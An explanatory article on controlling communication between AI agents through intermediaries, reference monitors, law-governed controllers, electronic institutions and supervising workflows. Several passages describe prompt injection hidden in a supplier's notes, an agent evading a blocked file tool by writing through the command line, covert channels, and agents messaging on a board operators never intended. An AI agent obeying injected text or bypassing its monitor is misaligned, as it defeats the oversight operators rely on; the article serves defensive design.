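# Communication between AI agents through controlled intermediaries

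## What an intermediary between agents does

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again.

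An intermediary is a component outside the agents through which their messages must pass. On a direct channel, by contrast, no third component can check or stop a message. Engineers also call intermediaries relays, gateways or brokers, and some do little more than forward what they receive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three purposes of the wider class of such external systems: attributing actions to particular agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harmful actions.

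When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found many organisations with several agents but few that had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a job. An exchange between two companies' agents is therefore a little ahead of common practice, but it shows every function an intermediary can have.

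### One request for a quote

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a supplier's sales agent for the price of 400 steel brackets. The request goes through an intermediary between the two companies.

The intermediary first authenticates the sender, which means establishing which agent sent the message. The buyer's agent signs the message with a secret key, and the intermediary checks the signature against a matching public key. This part of the technology works well. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests on messages in A2A, an open protocol for communication between agents from different makers or organisations. The checking layer rejected all 100 messages from impersonators, all 100 with altered text and all 100 replays, in which an attacker resends an old message.

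Even when the signature is valid, the intermediary must decide whether the buyer's agent may ask for this quote. It runs a policy check, a fixed rule on who may send what to whom. The buyer's rule might let the agent request prices from approved suppliers but not place orders. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed governance system for agents, a central provider compares both agents' contact policies before they may talk and checks that the initiating agent has sessions left in its allowance. Current security practice is to repeat such a decision for each request, based on identity, resource and context. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) notes that being inside the company network does not by itself justify granting a request.

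The A2A tests also show that a system can get authentication right and authorisation wrong. In one test, the testers widened the permission that a patient had passed to a hospital so that it included approving a reimbursement. All the messages had valid signatures, and the layer under test accepted the change. It verified the path along which the permission had travelled but did not compare the permission at one step with the permission at the next. This was a single trial of one layer, and another layer might still have refused the request.

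The intermediary then checks the message's content. Pattern matching can catch an account number or a missing delivery date, while a language model can judge whether the text is a request for a quote. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likens this role to a firewall that inspects the meaning of incoming messages, whereas a conventional firewall deals with their transport. The check is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text an agent will read, such as a web page, a file or another agent's message, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart.

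In the bracket example, the danger is mostly in the supplier's reply. Its product notes could include an instruction for the buyer's agent to accept the price at once and forward its other offers. Such attacks have already happened outside the laboratory. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, cite cases in which attackers used the contents of a code repository to extract private keys from a coding assistant, and calendar invitations to steer personal assistants.

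The intermediary also has to find the recipient. The buyer's agent may name only the supplier's sales desk, and the intermediary looks up the current address in a registry. If the agents discover each other while work is under way, the newcomer must be verified before anyone connects it.

The intermediary then records the sender, recipient, time, rule applied and result, often with the message itself. This audit log is more reliable when the agent cannot write to it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, examined widely used coding agents and found that each keeps its own transcript in files that its own tools can modify. Moving the log to the intermediary removes that weakness. Making the log tamper-evident, so that later changes to entries can be detected, also guards against tampering by whoever runs the intermediary.

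The intermediary then delivers the message, refuses it or holds it. Holding deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a monitor that can only deliver or refuse has to decide before it has much evidence. The best measure here of what a third option is worth comes from Kairos, although it monitors a single agent's file and network operations rather than messages between agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents work with, Kairos cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks with Kairos (85.1%) as without a defense (82.7%). A stricter version, which refused everything the fixed policy could not approve, was no safer within experimental error and completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks.

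When an intermediary holds a message, the delay matters little if the sending agent can do other work in the meantime. It matters more for a request for a quote, because the buyer's agent needs the price before it can compare offers. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) distinguishes between the infrastructure accepting a message and the receiving agent completing the work, so a delivery receipt does not show whether a quote is coming.

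### Forty-five links or ten

An intermediary can reduce the number of links that agents need. If each of n agents has a direct link to every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 links, because each agent has n − 1 links and every link is shared by two agents. Ten agents then need 45 links, and a hundred need 4,950. With one intermediary, each agent needs only one link, so ten agents need ten links and a hundred need a hundred. The totals for direct links are maximums, since some pairs of agents may not need to communicate, such as a purchasing agent and the agent that books meeting rooms.

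Using an intermediary instead of direct links mostly saves work on upkeep. Each direct link needs an address, keys, rules and some sort of log, and the operators at both ends have to keep these consistent. With an intermediary, adding an eleventh agent takes one new connection instead of ten, and the operator can cut off a compromised agent in one place. The number of decisions about who may talk to whom does not fall in the same way, because ten agents still form 45 pairs and a careful policy covers each of them.

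If ten agents communicate only through a single intermediary and it stops, all 45 pairs lose contact, whereas a broken direct link cuts off only one pair. An operator can run spare copies of the intermediary, which help if a machine crashes but not if the rule that every copy applies is mistaken.

An intermediary that inspects messages also concentrates access to their content, because the company that runs it, or an intruder who breaks into it, can read every buyer's requests and every supplier's prices. End-to-end encryption prevents this, but it also makes the content check impossible and leaves traffic patterns visible. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) assumed perfectly encrypted messages and examined what an observer could learn from seeing only which agent contacts which, when, and how much data flows. On a collection of real A2A traffic, a classifier identified the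 type of task at six times the rate of chance. In a live test setup, an attacker with the same limited view recognised a workflow from its opening and got a competing action in first in nearly every contested round. A rival of the bracket buyer could use this sort of knowledge. Dangol reports that the classifier failed on workflows of a shape it had not met in training. Agent traffic was also no easier to read than other structured traffic between machines, but it differs in that outsiders are in a position to read it.

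A few companies may already occupy such positions. Dangol traced 1,424 public endpoints listed for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that one provider stood in front of 42% of them and three providers in front of 75%. These figures measure hosting and come from a registry that changes fast. Each provider sees the traffic to the servers it fronts, which is much less than the whole pattern of who talks to whom.

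An intermediary's power over which agents may talk to each other is harder to measure. Under MAGIQ, an agent cannot get another agent's signed details until the provider approves the contact. The operator of such a directory could remove a supplier, and the supplier might notice only that requests for quotes had stopped. For competing firms, choosing the operator is therefore a commercial decision as well as a technical one.

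### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such intermediaries since well before language models. In the early 1970s, the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, which meant defending each machine against its own authorized users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

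Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions can't be relied on. It must always be invoked, because any program that bypasses it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in all cases. A Honeywell system of the period served as the bad example. It confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended the confinement whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

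An intermediary between agents can be judged by the same three conditions. Li and colleagues argue that rules written into an agent's own instructions fail all three, because the model may ignore them, injected text may override them, and nobody can prove what effect they have. A separate program that looks up the sender and recipient in a table meets the conditions much better. Checking content is harder, because a language model that judges messages is neither small nor provable, and part of its input is text the attacker wrote. Hempel and colleagues handle this by keeping the model out of the trusted core and letting it decide only the cases that the fixed policy defers.

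With agents, the hardest condition to meet is that the check must always be invoked. Agents are useful because they have tools, and many tools can carry a message. If the purchasing agent has email, a web browser, a command line and a folder it shares with the supplier, it can reach the supplier's agent in several ways that bypass the intermediary. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them, including files in a shared folder, and few operators could list all their links by that definition. Checking each tool separately does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that when an agent's file tool blocked it from writing a file, the agent could write the file through the command line. An agent can also write and run its own script, which would not appear on any list of tools.

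Much of the literature assumes that agents cannot bypass the intermediary. The threat model in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) has an attacker who cannot bypass or disable the monitor, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists the exclusion of alternative paths among its "deployment assumptions". This is a legitimate way to study the rest of a design, but it leaves the hardest part, preventing bypass, to whoever installs the system.

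Two remedies come closer to meeting the condition. The first is to isolate the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the principle that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Kairos applies it by running the whole agent in a small virtual machine whose file and network traffic all passes through the monitor, whichever tool or script produced it. The second is to have the receiving systems refuse anything that bypasses the intermediary. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the systems that an agent wants to change accept only the broker's credentials. A supplier could likewise have its sales agent ignore every request that did not arrive through the intermediary. Neither remedy is foolproof. Kairos still assumes that the monitored channels are the only ones, and it does not address covert channels, which smuggle information through something not meant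 to carry it. That assumption can fail in practice, as it did in 2026 when OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a board that their operators had never meant to provide.

### Recorded, stoppable, read

Suppose the purchasing agent, to speed things up, says in its request that the buyer would pay up to nine euros a bracket. The intermediary forwards the message within a fraction of a second and logs it in full. The buyer's staff can later see from the log exactly when the figure left the company and who received it.

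The intermediary could have stopped the message only if it made its decision before delivery and a rule or model was checking outgoing messages for price limits. An intermediary that forwards messages first and logs them afterwards can keep a flawless record but cannot prevent anything. Hempel and colleagues therefore list two separate benefits of their monitor, a complete record of what the agent did and a point at which a human can intervene.

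An intermediary may allow a human to intervene without anyone doing so. A person may read a request before it is sent, the next morning, or never. A fixed rule can also block a message that nobody sees, and an operator may watch the traffic live without being able to stop it. Reid and colleagues distinguish logging, prevention and oversight in their framework. They treat logging as a foundation on which other controls depend, prevention as a control in its own right, and oversight as the practice of keeping activity visible enough for responsible people to interpret it and step in. They also warn that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can react.

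Ten agents that each send one message a minute produce 600 messages an hour. A person who spends thirty seconds on each can read 120 an hour, so reading every message before delivery would take five people working without a break. An operator with fewer reviewers has to choose which messages to hold for human review.

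## Early agent systems that checked every message

Researchers built such intermediaries well before language models, when "agent" could mean any program or person that exchanged messages with others. They faced the bracket buyer's problem, in which programs from different owners had to work together but the owners had little reason to trust each other's software to follow the rules. Two groups, one at Rutgers University in New Jersey and one at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, responded by putting a checking program next to every agent.

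### A law and a controller for each agent

The Rutgers scheme, which Minsky and Ungureanu describe in *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), gives each agent a controller, a trusted program between the agent and the network. All the controllers in a group carry the same law. Each controller also keeps a small record about its agent, called the control state, which might hold the agent's role or remaining budget. The agent cannot access this record directly.

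Formally, the law is a function of an event and the control state of the agent where the event occurs. It returns a ruling, which is a list of operations for the controller to carry out. A message normally causes two events, one when it reaches the sender's controller and one when it reaches the recipient's. The operations include forwarding a message to another controller, delivering it to an agent and updating the control state. They can also change a message or give it a different sender. If the list is empty, the controller does nothing, so a message that no rule covers goes no further.

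Minsky and Ungureanu's running example is a database whose clients pay one unit of budget per query. The same machinery can enforce a purchasing budget if the law charges the price of an order instead. Suppose agent x sends an order of value v to supplier y, and x's control state contains a budget b. The rule is then:

- if 0 < v ≤ b, replace b with b − v and forward the order to y;
- otherwise, do nothing.

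The purchasing agent starts with a budget of 100 and sends an order for 60. Since 60 is no more than 100, its controller reduces the budget to 40 and forwards the order to the supplier's controller, which delivers it. The agent then sends an order for 50, which exceeds 40, so the ruling is empty and the supplier never receives the order. The purchasing agent receives no notice of this unless the law includes a rule that sends one. Without the lower limit, an order for −50 would pass the test and raise the budget from 40 to 90.

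Sending both orders at the same instant doesn't get around the limit. A controller rules on an agent's events one at a time, so the first order to arrive changes the budget before the controller checks the second.

A law can also redirect a message. Because members of a group may be people, who take part through a web browser, a rule could send every order above 50 to a purchasing manager instead of the supplier. The scheme therefore supports review before delivery without any added mechanism.

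### Separate and shared budgets

The buyer's controller can check the budget without a central server or information about other agents because the order contains its value and the control state contains the budget. The supplier's side must also be able to verify that the buyer's controller applied the right law, so the sending controller attaches a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the law's text. The receiving controller rejects any message whose hash does not match its own law.

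Giving each agent its own controller also avoids a bottleneck. A central coordinator that takes 2 milliseconds per message can handle at most 500 messages a second for the whole group. Minsky and Ungureanu calculate that n agents with a controller each could exchange 500n messages a second, or 5,000 for ten agents, if traffic is even and a controller takes 1 millisecond per event. Over long distances, they estimate that controllers add about 2% to the normal transfer time, while a central coordinator adds about 100% because every message makes two long trips instead of one. These estimates use assumed timings, and the controllers in their prototype took about 3.5 milliseconds per event.

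The 2% figure also assumes that each controller runs on its agent's own machine, where the agent's owner could tamper with it. For better security, Minsky and Ungureanu would have a trusted authority run the controllers elsewhere. Each message then makes three long trips, and the added delay rises to about 200%, twice that of a central coordinator. The scheme is therefore fastest when the controllers are easiest to tamper with, although a reference monitor is required to be tamper-proof. Their paper mainly deals with accidental violations, such as a bug in an agent's code. They say that protecting against deliberate violations requires an operator to certify the controllers and have them sign their messages.

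A budget that two agents share is harder to enforce. Suppose two purchasing agents may together spend 100. If each agent's controller holds its own copy of that figure, both agents can place an order for 60, and the company spends 120 even though each controller applied the law correctly. Giving each agent 50 keeps the total within 100, but an agent that wants to place an order for 60 must then ask the other for 10. The other agent's controller subtracts the 10 from its budget and sends it to the first agent's controller, which adds it before letting the order go out.

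These extra messages take time and can get lost. If the transfer fails on the way, the 10 units belong to neither agent. Minsky and Ungureanu add a rule that returns them to the sender when its controller learns of the failure. If an agent makes no query for ten seconds, another rule sends its budget back to the regulator, the agent that hands out budgets.

The company could instead keep the shared budget in one place and send every order there first. Minsky and Ungureanu show that their scheme can reproduce any central policy this way, but the company then has a central server again, with its delays and its single point of failure. A limit on the whole company is therefore harder to enforce than a limit on each agent.

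### The fish market

In many markets the important facts are inherently shared. In the fishing port of Blanes, in Catalonia, an auction house sells the day's catch box by box. The auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer says "mine". Whether a bid is valid depends on which box is for sale, the current price and whether someone else has already spoken, so a record of one buyer's budget is not enough to check it.

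Noriega (1997), in *Agent Mediated Auctions*, used this market as a metaphor for auctions between software agents. The Barcelona group's work on it grew into electronic institutions, which are virtual environments where software enforces rules on who may say what, and when. *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*, by Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues, describes an early version in which each trader reached the market only through a program called a remote control. A buyer's agent could send it only three kinds of message: a request for admission with a name and password, a bid, and an exit. The bid contained no text, and no price either, because the auctioneer had already called one.

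If several buyers bid at the same price, the auctioneer restarted the round at a higher price, and after a set number of ties the software picked a winner at random. A buyer who bid without enough credit paid a fine, and one who could not pay it had to leave the room. In the sample tournament that Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues describe, the fine and the price increase at the restart were each a quarter of the price. A buyer with 1,000 pesetas who bid for a box at 1,200 would lose 300, and bidding would resume at 1,500. A fine makes more sense here than for the purchasing agent, because an unfunded bid interrupts the sale for everyone, while a blocked order inconveniences only the buyer.

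The software also had a trace tool that recorded every message and transaction so an auditor could replay an auction step by step. The checks on bids did not depend on anyone using it.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented a general platform that can run any institution from a written specification. The specification divides the institution's work into scenes, such as admission, auction and settlement. Each scene is a graph whose nodes are stages of a conversation and whose arcs are messages that move it from one stage to the next. An agent's role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer, determines which messages it may send and which scenes it may enter. In the Blanes example, a buyer passes from admission to the auction room and then to settlement, and the rules can keep a buyer from leaving before it has paid.

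Each agent communicates through a program called a governor, which has much the same role as a controller in the Rutgers system. The governor passes the agent's message to a scene manager, a program that tracks one scene. The scene manager checks whether the message matches an arc leading from the current stage and meets any conditions on that arc. If it does, the scene manager advances the scene and sends the message to the recipients' governors, which pass it on to their agents. Otherwise, the sender's governor reports the failure.

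Esteva and colleagues show such a refusal in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. A buyer called BIGWire asked for zero units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the demand because it broke a condition in the specification. Governors also track obligations. For example, when a buyer accepts an offer, its governor can record a duty to pay and clear it once the payment message arrives.

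A scene manager makes shared rules easier to enforce than in the Rutgers design, because one program tracks the state of the whole auction. All the messages in a scene must then pass through that program, although different scenes can run on different machines. The approach reached real fish markets. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) presents a system that lets people buy remotely in several markets at once with the help of software agents, under the traditional auction procedures.

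An agent in these institutions cannot break a rule, because its governor blocks the attempt, and nobody can change the rules while the institution is running. In *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, Noriega (2007) thinks this strictness suits commerce, where the parties want stable terms and clear liability. He is less sure about medicine, where physicians sometimes have to depart from a protocol to treat an unusual case. For public procurement, he raises but does not answer the question of whether the software should only record a breach it cannot avoid, impose a penalty or bring in a human authority.

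### Facilitators that made introductions

Other agent systems of the period used intermediaries mainly to help agents find one another. The best known was built around KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, developed in a research programme funded by the US defence research agency ARPA. A KQML message labels its content with a term such as "ask" or "subscribe" to show what the sender wants the recipient to do with it. *Language & Protocol for Intelligent Agent Interoperability* (Finin, Fritzson and McKay, 1992) proposed that an application should only need to know how to reach a facilitator, a program that would pass its messages on.

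*KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes several ways an agent could use a facilitator. If asked to "broker" a question, the facilitator found an agent that could answer, forwarded the question and returned the reply. If asked to "recommend" an agent, it supplied a name and the asking agent then contacted that agent directly, so the facilitator could not stop or record their messages. KQML software ignored the content of a message, except to find where it began and ended. A facilitator could still route messages by subject, using an optional description that the sender attached.

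The Open Agent Architecture worked in a similar way. According to *The open agent architecture* (1999), its agents declared their capabilities and requested services. A facilitator used those declarations to find an agent for each request and coordinated the work. This method can find a supplier of brackets, but it does not determine whether the buyer is allowed to order any. Controllers and governors make that decision.

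The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, began work in 1996 and published its own message language, which AMELI used between agents and their governors. FIPA became a committee of the IEEE Computer Society in 2005. Its standards remained in use mostly among researchers, and the newer A2A protocol defines its own message format.

### Free text in a typed message

Controllers and governors make no assumptions about how an agent works inside. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) describes a later architecture that also controls the flow of messages without using any information about the components' code. This is useful for language-model agents, because nobody can reliably predict their behaviour from their code. If a prompt injection causes the purchasing agent to order 500 worth of brackets when it has 40 left,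 the controller blocks the order just as it would block one caused by a bug.

The protection covers only the parts of a message that the law checks. Under Minsky and Ungureanu's database law, the controller checks the client's budget but not the query itself. That was reasonable when the recipient was a database, which would do little with a query except answer it, but a language model acts on whatever text it reads.

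Suppose the order form has fields for the item, value, delivery date and notes. The purchasing agent enters a value of 40 and writes in the notes: "This is the first tenth of an order for 400. Invoice the rest in January." The controller subtracts 40 from the budget and forwards the form. The supplier's agent reads the note and may book an order for 400. The notes could also reveal the buyer's price limit or carry a prompt injection. In each case, every field has the right type, the budget check passes and the log shows an order within the limit.

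Electronic institutions avoided this problem by assuming a shared language. In Noriega's 2007 paper, the institution fixes the meaning of that language and the participants adopt it. At the Blanes auction, a buyer who says "mine" commits to buying one box at one price, and the auction house makes sure the buyer pays. An institution can fix the meaning of a bid in the same way for two language models, but not the meaning of every sentence they might write in a notes field.

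The obvious remedy is to remove the notes field, and some designers of language-model agents have returned to typed messages partly for this reason. The fish market's bid went furthest. It had no content, so a buyer could signal little except by choosing when to bid. But a purchasing agent limited to typed messages could not ask whether the brackets also come in stainless steel unless the form's designer had anticipated the question.

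## Supervising workflows in place of direct calls

A less restrictive way to control free text is to let agents write anything but not send it themselves. In a supervising workflow, an ordinary program calls each agent in turn and passes the results between them, so the agents never call each other. The purchasing agent could ask about stainless steel in its reply, and the program would determine who, if anyone, receives the question.

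Akka, a company that sells a platform for building agent systems, advises developers in *Inter-agent communications* to "never allow direct agent-to-agent communications", mostly for reasons of reliability and reuse. Language models answer slowly and unpredictably, calls time out, and networks can split into parts that cannot reach each other. Some code has to decide when to give up, try again or change the goal. If that code is inside an agent, the agent becomes hard to reuse. Akka's example is a travel planner that itself calls an airline agent, a weather agent and a traffic agent. The planner only works in that one arrangement, whereas a weather agent that calls no other agent can be used in any workflow.

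These are good reasons to move retries and sequencing out of the agents, but weaker reasons to ban direct calls entirely, since a shared software library could also handle a time-out on a direct call. Akka has a commercial interest in a ban because it sells a workflow engine, which runs such workflows and recovers them after failures, and promotes it on its product page *Always completes*. Its newer guide, *Multi-agent coordination*, is less strict. It accepts either a workflow or an agent as the supervisor, allows teams whose members message each other, and recommends a single agent wherever one is enough.

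Akka also warns against hiding a call to another agent inside a tool, such as an MCP tool, because the call then bypasses the workflow and has no automatic retry or time-out. Akka allows agent protocols such as A2A for calling an agent at another company, as long as the workflow makes the call.

### A purchase, step by step

Akka's *Multi-agent orchestration* contains a short program in which a weather agent produces a forecast and a second agent uses it to suggest activities. The bracket buyer could follow the same pattern, with a quote agent that collects offers from suppliers and an order agent that places the order.

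The workflow first saves the request for 400 brackets, then calls the quote agent with a time limit (60 seconds in Akka's program). The agent returns an offer of €8.50 per bracket, or €3,400 in total, with the supplier's notes.

The workflow saves this result before it does anything else. Akka's *Orchestration* describes how the engine does this through event sourcing. The engine stores each change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old state, and takes a snapshot of the whole state from time to time. If the machine crashes after the save, the restarted workflow continues with the next step without asking for the quote again.

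The workflow then validates the offer. Akka's program has no such step and copies the forecast straight into the next request. For a purchase, a few lines of code can check that the supplier is on the approved list, that the quantity is 400, and that the price times the quantity matches the total and is within the budget. The workflow can also pass on only the fields it has checked and drop the supplier's notes, where a prompt injection is most likely.

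In Akka's program, however, dropping the notes would not be enough. Both agents work in the same session and share its memory, so the second agent already has the forecast in its context even if the workflow leaves it out of the request. The supplier's notes could reach the order agent the same way, bypassing the validation, so the buyer would have to give the two agents separate sessions.

The workflow then chooses the next step. It might call the order agent if the total is €5,000 or less, and otherwise pause until a manager approves the purchase, even if that takes days. Akka advises developers to check that the workflow is waiting for an approval when one arrives, and that the sender has the authority to give it.

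Calling the order agent is riskier than calling the quote agent because an order commits the company to a purchase. If the call times out, the order may already have gone through, and if the workflow simply tries again, the company may receive 800 brackets. Akka describes the same problem in a program that charges a customer's wallet, where a time-out doesn't show whether the charge went through. The step should therefore be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The workflow can put the same order number on every attempt so that the supplier can ignore a number it has already processed.

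Akka's weather program allows two retries and then goes to an error step that only ends the run. A purchase may also need compensation, a step that reverses earlier work. If the order goes through but the workflow then fails to book a truck, a compensating step cancels the order. Engineers call this arrangement a saga, and Microsoft's *Saga orchestration* also applies it to agents. Compensation can't undo everything. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and it still knows what the buyer was willing to pay.

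Akka promises in its description of the engine that each step runs once and only once, but warns in its coordination guide that saving progress "does not make external actions exactly once". The warning is the one to rely on, because if the machine crashes after the supplier accepts the order but before the workflow saves the confirmation, the engine cannot distinguish this from an order that was never sent.

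A time-out does not necessarily stop the agent either. Akka notes that an autonomous agent, which runs its own loop until it finishes a task, keeps working after the step waiting for it times out. It could order the brackets just after the workflow has bought them elsewhere. Akka's remedy for slow agents is a step that only starts the task and saves its identifier. Another component sends the result to the workflow when the agent finishes.

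### Saved steps as an audit log

A workflow that saves its steps for recovery also produces an audit log. An investigator can see what each agent returned, in what order, and which step came next. The workflow logs each result before passing it to the next agent, so a validation rule, or a manager reviewing the result while the workflow is paused, can still block it.

Recovering a workflow takes less information than auditing it. The state in Akka's weather program holds only the user's question, the forecast and the final answer, not the agents' own tool calls. Suppose the quote agent writes to five suppliers, tells one of them the buyer's price limit and receives two offers. The saved steps would show the winning offer but not the leak, the losing offer or the web pages the agent read. To record those, the operator needs a component between the agent and its tools, such as a gateway that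 logs each call.

### Queues and shared workspaces

A message broker also lets agents avoid direct calls, without a program that fixes the order of work. An agent publishes a message to a queue, and any program that subscribes to the queue receives it. The publisher does not need to know the subscribers. Akka recommends brokers for connecting separate services, but warns that agents working towards a common goal lose their shared state and any system-wide guardian when they communicate through one.

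In the bracket purchase, the quote agent would publish its offer, and both the order agent and a budget checker would receive it. The order may go out before the checker approves it unless the developer makes the order agent wait. The broker could authenticate both programs and log every message without detecting anything wrong because, unlike the scene managers of electronic institutions, it does not track which message should come first.

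In a shared workspace, agents read from and write to a common store. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a workspace in which an agent can publish finished work, search the store, or open a message by its address. Agents cannot edit or delete messages. Each message lists the earlier ones it builds on, and the store rejects it if any of those does not exist or if the agent has not explained what each contributed. Searches return up to a fixed number of messages and favour those that later messages cite.

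The citations let an investigator trace an answer back through the work it rests on. They also improved results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions whose evidence is scattered across many web documents. Eight agents running a small model answered 60.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.8% when the ranking did not use citations. However, a citation shows only that another agent relied on a message, and the store never checks whether the message is true.

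Qi and colleagues also tested what happens when agents randomly miss steps. A rival system coordinated by an agent lost more than half its score when agents missed one step in five, because it could not cope with losing its coordinator. This counts against agent coordinators more than against workflow engines, which can resume from the last saved step.

### A coordinator or peers

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five arrangements with the same prompts, tools and computing budget: a single agent, a group whose members exchanged nothing, a group under a coordinator, a group of peers that debated directly, and a hybrid of the last two. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. An earlier version, summarised by Kim and Liu (2026)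 in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, had 180.

The coordinator in these tests was a language model that divided the task and checked the workers' results, so it resembles Akka's agent supervisor more than a fixed workflow. In the group without exchange, a final step joined the answers without comparing them. A workflow that passes results along without validating them has the same weakness.

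Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor for each arrangement, with the single agent set at 1. The factor was 7.8 for peers that communicated directly and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. It was 5.1 for the hybrid and 17.2 for agents that exchanged nothing.

These factors do not mean that a group gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The single agent failed at least 37% of the tasks on every benchmark, so no group could fail more than 2.7 times as often. Kim and colleagues estimated the factors from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that coordination failures cause. For failed tasks they use a separate ratio,

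A = (1 − P_group) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks solved. This came to only about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the larger factors had no significant effect of their own on success once the other measures of coordination were included.

A simple calculation shows why checking matters more than a central position. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which takes the figures 17.2 and 4.4 from Kim and colleagues, considers n agents that each make an error independently with probability p, where any surviving error spoils the result. It concludes that the group fails at most n times as often as one agent, since 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d). For three agents, the limit is 0.75 if the coordinator catches three errors in four, but 3 if it catches none, the same as without any checking.

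The success rates on five of the benchmarks show no consistent winner:

| Task | Single agent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

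Peers did better than the coordinator on office tasks and web research, and their performance fell less on planning. The coordinator did slightly better on financial analysis, where one worker could read the news while another read company filings. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the one before, so splitting up the work mostly added messages. On the sixth benchmark, which tested command-line work, the coordinator reduced the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%.

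Many of these differences are small, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration. The peers' lead in web research was also inconsistent when Kim and colleagues tested three newer models. Peers beat the coordinator 50% to 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, lost 40% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash, and tied with GPT-5.2. The study's most robust result is that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The first question for the bracket buyer is therefore whether the purchase needs two agents.

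Later experiments complicate the coordinator's advantage, because the central agent limited the spread of workers' errors but passed its own to every agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) planted a false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in two systems with a central agent. When the claim started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. When it started with the central agent, the rate was 100% in both.

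A workflow program can pass a false claim to the next agent even though it has no beliefs for the claim to change. In the systems that Xie and colleagues arranged as chains, the error spread from one agent to the next. Later corrections also came after more contaminated work, with an average of 1.0 rounds before a correction at the second step and 3.9 before one at the sixth. A workflow should therefore validate each result as it arrives, rather than only the final order.

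### What direct exchange offers

A workflow that passes on only fixed fields has the same limit as a typed order form. If the quote agent learns that stainless steel brackets cost ten cents more, it can't tell the order agent unless the developer planned for that. Two agents in direct contact could settle the matter in two messages.

A coordinator that summarises one worker's findings for another can also lose details, but the evidence does not show that this loss is usually decisive. In the error analysis by Kim and colleagues, agents overlooked already established information in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator and 11.2% of cases among peers.

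Coordinators can also become a bottleneck, because every result has to fit into one model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses the limit as Nm ≤ W, for N agents that each send m tokens to a coordinator with a window of W tokens. If each agent sends 4,000 tokens and the window holds 128,000, the coordinator can take in results from at most 32 agents. The paper predicts that adding agents beyond this limit can dilute the useful information. A fixed program avoids the limit because it has no context window, but the limit still applies to an agent that combines all the results.

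Agents that message each other directly avoid this limit only if each reads just some of the messages. Qi and colleagues tested a debate on BrowseComp-Plus in which every agent read every message. Going from two agents to sixteen raised token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

The best argument for direct exchange concerns work that nobody can plan in advance. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *After agents, part 2*, argues that a system with fixed connections can only be as complex as its developer had time to make it. He would let agents find and recruit each other through a registry, under rules that could, for example, require every answer to pass through a guardrail agent before it reaches the user.

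*SwarmResearch* (2026) provides some evidence for leaving the plan open. Its coordinating agent decided as it went how many agents to run in parallel and how long to pursue each line of work. This beat the best fixed combination of the two settings on four of five tasks and almost matched it on the fifth. But a coordinator still directed the other agents, so the result favours flexible plans without showing that agents need direct channels.

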